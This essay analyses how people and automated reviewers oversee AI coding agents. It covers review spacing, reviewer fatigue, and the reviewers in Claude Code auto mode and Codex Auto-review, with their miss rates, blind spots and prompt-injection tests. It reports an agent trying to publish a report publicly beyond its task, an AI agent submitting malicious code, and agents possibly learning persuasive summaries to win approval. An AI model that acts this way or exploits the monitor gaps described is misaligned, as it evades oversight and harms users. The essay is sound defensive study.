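When errors cluster, fewer runs go wrong, but those that do contain more errors. If each step depends only on the one before it, the software engineering figures imply that 57% of 28-step runs contain an error, compared with 75% if errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate.

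The average number of harmful actions doesn't depend on clustering. At a risk of 0.1% per action, a run of 500 actions has an average of 0.5 harmful ones. These would affect 39% of runs if they occurred independently, but 10% if they came five at a time. A company can therefore estimate its total losses by adding up the risks of individual actions, but it needs to know about clustering to estimate how many runs will be free of harm.

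Checks are better used on the actions with the largest expected loss, wherever they fall in the run, than on every action after the agent has used up a risk budget set for the run. Zhang and colleagues tried the risk-budget approach in the CASEL simulation, and it raised the share of harmful runs from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once a run had exhausted its budget, the system used its checks on low-risk actions near the end.

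The risk of failure may also change during a run, which would affect where reviews belong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found roughly this pattern in 10,664 runs, but the rate of decline depended heavily on the kind of task.

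Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate, has since concluded that the rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data, on success at longer and longer tasks, can't establish this. The rate can appear to decline even if it is constant within each task, because some tasks are harder than others. For five leading models, repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that the rate rises within a task, but only under assumptions that the data can't test. A rising rate would be a reason to review more often towards the end of a task, and a falling rate would be a reason to review more often at the start.

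### Spacing reviews of reversible work

When people can undo an agent's mistakes, the loss is mostly the time it takes to redo the work. If someone reviews the agent's work every *n* steps and each review costs *c*, reviewing costs *c*/*n* per step.

If the agent makes an error with probability *p* at each step, a batch of *n* steps contains an error about *p* · *n* of the time. The error falls halfway through the batch on average, and everything after it needs redoing, at a cost of *w* per step. That makes *p* · *n* · *w* · *n*/2 per batch, or *p* · *w* · *n*/2 per step. The total cost per step is

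*c*/*n* + *p* · *w* · *n*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at *n* = √(2*c* / (*p* · *w*)). If a review takes 2 minutes, 2% of steps go wrong and each step takes 1 minute to redo, the best interval is about 14 steps. Reviewing every 7 or every 28 steps instead raises the total by only about a quarter. Agents have to improve a lot before reviews can become much rarer, because cutting the error rate to a quarter only doubles the interval.

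Computer engineers have used the same formula since 1974 to decide how often a long-running program should save its state. They also call each save a checkpoint. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation, and *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) describes the same trade-off between the time spent saving and the work lost to each error.

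Saxena and colleagues warn that the formula fails when a system takes a long time to detect errors. This is a serious problem for human review because when a reviewer misses an error, the agent keeps building on it until at least the next review. If each review has an independent chance *h* of finding the error, the best interval becomes √(*c* / (*p* · *w* · (1/*h* − 1/2))). In the example, it drops from 14 steps to 8 when *h* is 50%, and to 4 when *h* is 17%. Following the formula therefore means reviewing more often when reviewers are worse, which would be a mistake if frequent requests are the reason they are worse.

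The formula doesn't work for irreversible actions. In the formula, an error does a little more damage with each step until someone finds it, but deleting the only copy of the invoices does all its damage at once, so a review three steps later is as useless as one 100 steps later. The manager could review the agent's 50 moves and renames every 14 steps, but has to check the deletions before they happen and judge each by the break-even rule.

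Reversible work can be hard to identify. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model reviewed 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restored agent can also repeat an action it has already taken, such as a payment.

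### When users should check an agent's progress

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed model and tested its advice on people. They began by watching eight participants supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. The participants usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went back to the start, searched for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

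The model estimates how long each of these stages takes and how likely each step is to go wrong. Working backwards from the end of the task, it takes each step that the user might have verified last, calculates the expected time to finish for each possible next checkpoint, and picks the checkpoint with the shortest time. In one five-step example, the first two steps each have a 70% chance of success and the other three have 85% or 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

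To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

The average time per task fell from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the extra checks. Nearly all of the saving came from early errors:

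| Position of the error | Change in time with the model's checkpoints |
| --- | --- |
| Early | about 29% faster |
| Middle | about 2% faster |
| Late | 4.5% slower |

The 13.5% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks only slow those runs down. On the other hand, their even mix of error positions probably includes too few early errors, because when every step carries the same risk, the first error is most likely to come early.

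The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with checks at random steps. The best random schedule had about the same number of checks and took only slightly longer. Positions should matter more when some steps are much riskier than others. When Zhou and colleagues gave steps 6 to 9 of a 16-step task a lower success rate, the model placed more checks there.

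In the model, a user who checks the work always recognises an error, though people in the first study failed to identify one in 5 of 40 trials. The model also counts only time. Under it, a user should check almost every step of a 16-step task if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but check only once, at the end, if the agent gets 99% right. Checking only at the end is sensible for editing a picture but dangerous for deleting files, because an agent that gets 99% of steps right would still have a 15% chance of making at least one error before anyone looked. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible actions to future work and suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

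### A reviewer with limited capacity

The models so far treat the catch rate as fixed, but Turan makes it depend on how many requests the reviewer has already answered. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of *C* requests, after which the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

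The requests come from Turan's 125 coding-agent actions, of which Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones the system should block. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer and the rest ran without review. Turan then varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through:

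| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for approval more often reduces safety here because harmless requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of 125 actions are dangerous and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the system sends only the 25 riskiest actions, and 15 of those are dangerous, the reviewer catches all 15. If it sends all 125 in random order, the average catch rate falls to about 48% and the reviewer catches fewer than 10.

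This works only if the system is good at choosing which actions to send to the reviewer. If it picked 25 actions at random, about 4 would be dangerous, and the reviewer would do much worse than by looking at everything. So cutting the number of prompts is not safer in itself, and a company that does it needs evidence that the actions it stops asking about are mostly harmless.

Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Without fatigue, the same scores lead to the opposite advice. Turan weighted missing an action that should be blocked 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest total loss was then to ask about almost everything.

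The reviewer's initial catch rate matters too. A rate that starts at 100% can fall a long way, but Anthropic's testers started at around 17%. Suppose a run of 200 actions contains 4 harmful ones, 3 of them among the 50 riskiest, and the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 requests and then stays there. On average, 3.67 harmful actions would get through if the agent asked about only the riskiest 50, and 3.74 if it asked about all 200. Asking less is still slightly safer and saves 150 reviews, but nearly all the harmful actions get through either way.

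The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which uses a differently shaped curve. Its simulated experts improve at first as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve, and start fresh in the next session. The system learns to send hard cases to a person who is still alert and to handle more of them itself later in the session. It beat methods that ignore fatigue, but the tests used image-labelling tasks and simulated people whose fatigue followed the kind of curve the system was built to handle.

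### What the models take as given

All these calculations need a figure for the risk, which companies rarely have. If an agent takes 3,000 actions without doing any harm, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. In the first example, a reviewer who catches 5% is no longer worth the cost once the risk falls below 1 in 1,250, so the company would need about 3,750 harmless actions to justify removing that checkpoint. An update to the agent could change the risk and make the earlier count useless.

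The loss is no easier to estimate. The manager who mistakes "Invoices_copy" for clutter would estimate that deleting it loses nothing, and the checkpoint is meant to correct that mistake. The break-even rule also evaluates each action separately, so it undervalues a checkpoint before an action that is harmful only in combination with earlier ones.

Independence is a strong assumption about reviewers as well as agents. A reviewer who misses an error at step 14 will probably miss it at step 28, because the misleading folder name is still there. More frequent reviews by the same person may therefore help less than the spacing formula predicts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that reviewers can also introduce errors.

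The fatigue curve is the least certain part, since Anthropic's figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Turan proposes measuring it with real reviewers and knows of no earlier study that has done so for agent actions. Such a study could follow the same people through several hundred prompts, with harmful requests at random positions and a break partway through. The break would test whether reviewers recover with rest, since Turan's simulated reviewer never recovers, while the one in the image-labelling study recovers completely between sessions. If rest restores the catch rate, a daily limit on prompts would help, but it would do little against habituation.

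## Software that reviews actions in place of the user

In Anthropic's experiment, people caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, while the software's catch rate stayed the same. An automated reviewer also takes none of the user's time when it allows an action, so a company can check far more actions than a person could read. But nobody looks at the harmful actions the software allows.

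### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, each action goes through a fixed series of checks until one of them settles the matter, according to Anthropic:

1. Claude Code compares the action with rules that the user or the company has written. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a permission prompt.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code allows actions that only read files, and edits to files in the project folder. It makes exceptions for sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings.
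3. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

Auto mode suspends the broadest rules in step 1, such as those that allow every command beginning with "python". Those rules would let the commands that can do the most damage run without review. They apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

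Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that the reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. The model reasons about the action at more length only if the filter flags it, which keeps the cost down.

The reviewing software is mainly meant to catch honest mistakes and actions that go further than the user asked. In one case at Anthropic, Claude Code tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The reviewing software blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

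In March the reviewer had just over 20 rules about what to block. The current documentation lists more than 40 kinds of action to block, including irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, changing production systems and weakening security settings. Some rules stop the agent from bypassing human approval elsewhere. By default, for example, it can't merge a pull request that no person has approved.

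### What the reviewer receives

When Claude Code sends an action for review, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, apart from reads and searches. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. Separate software scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

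The reviewer therefore can't be misled by much of what misleads people, but it also lacks facts that a person could look up. In the storage example, the manager asked the agent to tidy up. Anthropic says a general request like this doesn't authorize a specific destructive action, so the reviewer would probably block the deletion of "Invoices_copy". If the agent then asked and the manager replied "yes, delete Invoices_copy", the reviewer would probably allow it. It wouldn't have the contents of the two folders or the result of the agent's comparison, so it couldn't detect the manager's mistake.

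So the reviewer mostly checks whether the user authorized an action, and much less whether the action is a good idea. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Anthropic's Claude Code runs its own check for such changes and gives the reviewer the result as independent evidence. Comparing the contents of the two folders would provide similar evidence for the invoices.

### Decisions that the reviewer cannot make alone

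The reviewer's rules have two levels. The user can override an ordinary block by naming the exact action, but nothing the user writes in the conversation can override a "hard deny". The built-in hard deny covers sending code, passwords or other private data to an outside destination. To send such data anyway, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add other hard denies.

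A developer can add an exception that overrides a company's ordinary block rules, but not its hard denies. Rules in the permission system itself, from step 1, are firmer still because they apply before the reviewer is involved. They can also require a permission prompt for chosen actions, such as publishing code, while auto mode handles the rest.

Users can also set a limit in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The reviewer enforces it, but the limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

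Anthropic has returned to the user the decision whether Claude Code can delete critical folders, such as the user's whole home folder. The automated reviewer made this decision in an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. Claude Code now asks the user in the terminal and refuses the deletion if there is no answer within two minutes. After the user misses three of these prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately. Refusal is a safe default, but Claude Code doesn't recognize every command that would delete such a folder.

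Auto mode also turns off and prompts the user for permission after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Approving the prompt turns auto mode back on. In March, an unattended run ended at this point because nobody was there to ask. Now the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

Harmless work rarely triggers these limits by chance. At the 0.4% false refusal rate Anthropic measured in March, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 blocks. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. They can also mean that the agent keeps trying to do something harmful. A limit on attempts is useful in that case, because if each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed about 30% of the time. But the limit doesn't help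 when the reviewer allows a harmful action the first time, because the user never hears about it.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. At first, users had to switch it on. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise and API customers still started in Manual mode. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported on 28 September that version 2.1.283 had made auto mode the default for them too.

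Auto mode is still the default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Companies can turn it off. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, as do organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

### How Codex's reviewer differs

Codex's automated reviewer, Auto-review, dates from April 2026 and judges only requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer denies 7, and the agent finds another way in 4 of those cases, so the user answers only 3 requests instead of 720.

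| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some uses of connected apps |
| Results of earlier actions | Left out | Included where relevant |
| Agent's own messages | Left out | Included, except hidden reasoning |
| Response to repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

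According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, so it could in principle open both invoice folders and find that they differ. But it doesn't review deletions inside the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer would probably see the deletion but couldn't compare the folders.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's results because the two companies used different cases. OpenAI warns that Auto-review isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

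### Error rates in March and since

Anthropic's March post gives error rates for both stages of the reviewer, using real actions by its employees and artificial attempts to send private data out:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Actions beyond the request missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
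| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about a ninth of the dangerous real actions that the filter had flagged. This tradeoff makes sense for an agent that takes thousands of harmless actions. For a rare action that could do serious harm, it would be better to keep the filter's block and ask a person.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes and also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

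Since March, Anthropic has moved the reviewer to a newer model by default, added rules and given it more information about where data is going. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

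In August the reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the testers caught 13.6%. The reviewer's 11% miss rate doesn't show an improvement on its earlier 17%, because the commands were different. The experiment didn't report a false refusal rate, but if it was still the 0.4% given in the March post, the reviewer's d′ was about 3.9, far above the testers' estimated 0.8.

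Records of blocks in ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, contained a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false refusal rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. The figure would be stronger evidence if someone had checked how many of the blocks were justified.

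### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

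This evidence comes from real work, unlike the experiment with paid testers. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety software may flag sessions more often in one mode than in the other. Suppose serious harm occurs in 6 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes. If the software flags 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all those with serious harm, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions involve serious harm, even though the modes are equally safe. This could happen if blocked attempts in auto mode often trigger a flag. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

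The users and their tasks also differed. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and some people who liked it switched it off for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each action personally when the agent is working on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they include more dangerous work. Other differences could favour manual approval. For example, auto mode sessions may be longer, which would give the agent more opportunities to do harm.

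Another problem is that the grader was a model and had to judge how clearly the user had asked for an action. Misjudging consent was the main cause of the reviewer's misses in March. If the grader tends to make the same mistake, it will overlook some of the harmful actions that the reviewer allowed, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Having people grade a sample from both groups would show how large this effect is.

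Anthropic could remove the differences between users by choosing the starting mode at random for some new accounts and examining all their sessions, flagged or not. If serious harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 manual sessions, the test would need about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half. That is a lot for a research study but probably not for a product as widely used as Claude Code. Until someone runs such a test, the 6.3% and 2.4% figures are weak evidence that auto mode is safer and better evidence that it isn't far more dangerous.

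### Anthropic's argument for replacing the prompts

Anthropic bases its argument for auto mode on how users handle permission prompts. Software that catches most dangerous actions is a large improvement for users who approve by reflex or have turned prompts off.

The argument is weaker for users who read their approval prompts. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". At the time, auto mode was optional and aimed mainly at people who would otherwise skip all checks. It is now the default, so it also applies to careful users who never chose it, though they can switch back.

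Anthropic's best reply is that it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and that some customers do. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These are sensible checkpoints, but each depended on someone recognizing the risk in advance. A user who doesn't realize that a database is live won't know to switch out of auto mode.

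Removing permission prompts may also reduce oversight less than it seems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers using coding agents did little monitoring while the agent worked. They steered it beforehand by revising its plans and suggesting solutions, and they reviewed the results afterwards. Auto mode leaves both stages in place. But it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so users may lose some chances to correct a misunderstanding early.

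### Relying on a check that sometimes fails

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he worries that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, so that safety doesn't depend on a model judging every action correctly.

The 11% that the reviewer misses matters more as agents do more. Over 500 independent actions, each with a 0.1% risk of harm, a reviewer that catches 89% reduces the chance of any harm from 39% to about 5%. If people responded by letting agents take nine times as many actions, the chance would return to 39%. So far the increase in work seems much smaller. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though these users may already have differed from others.

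Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios, each repeated 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the reviewer's effect. In the same test, Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on an OpenAI model in Codex from 19% to 5.8%, which is clearer evidence that an automated reviewer can help. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

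Willison asked for more independent confirmation, which seems reasonable for results that a company commissioned about its own product. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against certain attacks that use malicious software packages.

The best reply to Willison is that strict limits have drawbacks too. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but difficult to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need access to the network. A limit also permits bad uses of the access it allows, so an agent that has to delete folders can still delete the wrong one. The two approaches work well together because an automated reviewer can check what the agent does within its limits.

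### Supporting the human reviewer instead

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build agents makes people worse at overseeing them, because users do less of the work themselves and so lose the skills and awareness they need to notice when something is wrong. Hawley made a related point about Patriot crews, who had to supervise automation without the expertise to question it.

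They also describe a possible feedback loop, which they predicted but did not observe. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading. This possibility gives developers a good reason not to treat approval as proof that an action was right.

Some of their proposals would change the product. Users would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. For example, the manager might list the folders that seem safe to delete before opening the agent's list. At high-stakes points, the system would offer alternatives, such as archiving a folder instead of deleting it, and prompt the user to say what evidence would change their mind. The agent would present related actions as a batch, and software would check whatever doesn't require judgment.

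Under other proposals, employers would plant known errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They would also watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Staff would regularly do the underlying work without AI, take compulsory breaks and share long reviews in shifts. Employers would drop output targets that discourage careful review, and have someone who doesn't benefit from approval make the decision. A reviewer outside the organization can have that independence. In a 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, an outside maintainer reviewed a malicious code change from an AI agent and stopped it.

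Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these proposals together, and the evidence for the individual proposals is mixed. Planting extra targets helped people find rare ones in laboratory searches, but telling people to verify an aid's instructions made no significant difference. A question about what would change the user's mind could become another box that people fill in without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

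The strongest objection is that careful review takes time, and nobody will do it for dozens of prompts a day. Breaks alone won't solve the problem, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Mitchell and colleagues can reply that the testers' task was badly designed. In the invoice experiment, a better screen raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both want people to review some decisions. Mitchell and colleagues want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, which requires software or fixed rules to handle the rest. Anthropic wants people to review the most dangerous changes. They differ on what software should decide, because Mitchell and colleagues would use it to check properties that need no judgment, while auto mode also decides whether a user's words amount to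 consent.

They also differ on whether people who remain responsible for an agent but rarely review its actions will still be able to judge the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's advice assumes they will, while Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. But clicking "approve" by reflex probably didn't maintain users' skills either. Regular practice on the underlying work seems more likely to preserve those skills than bringing back the old approval prompts.
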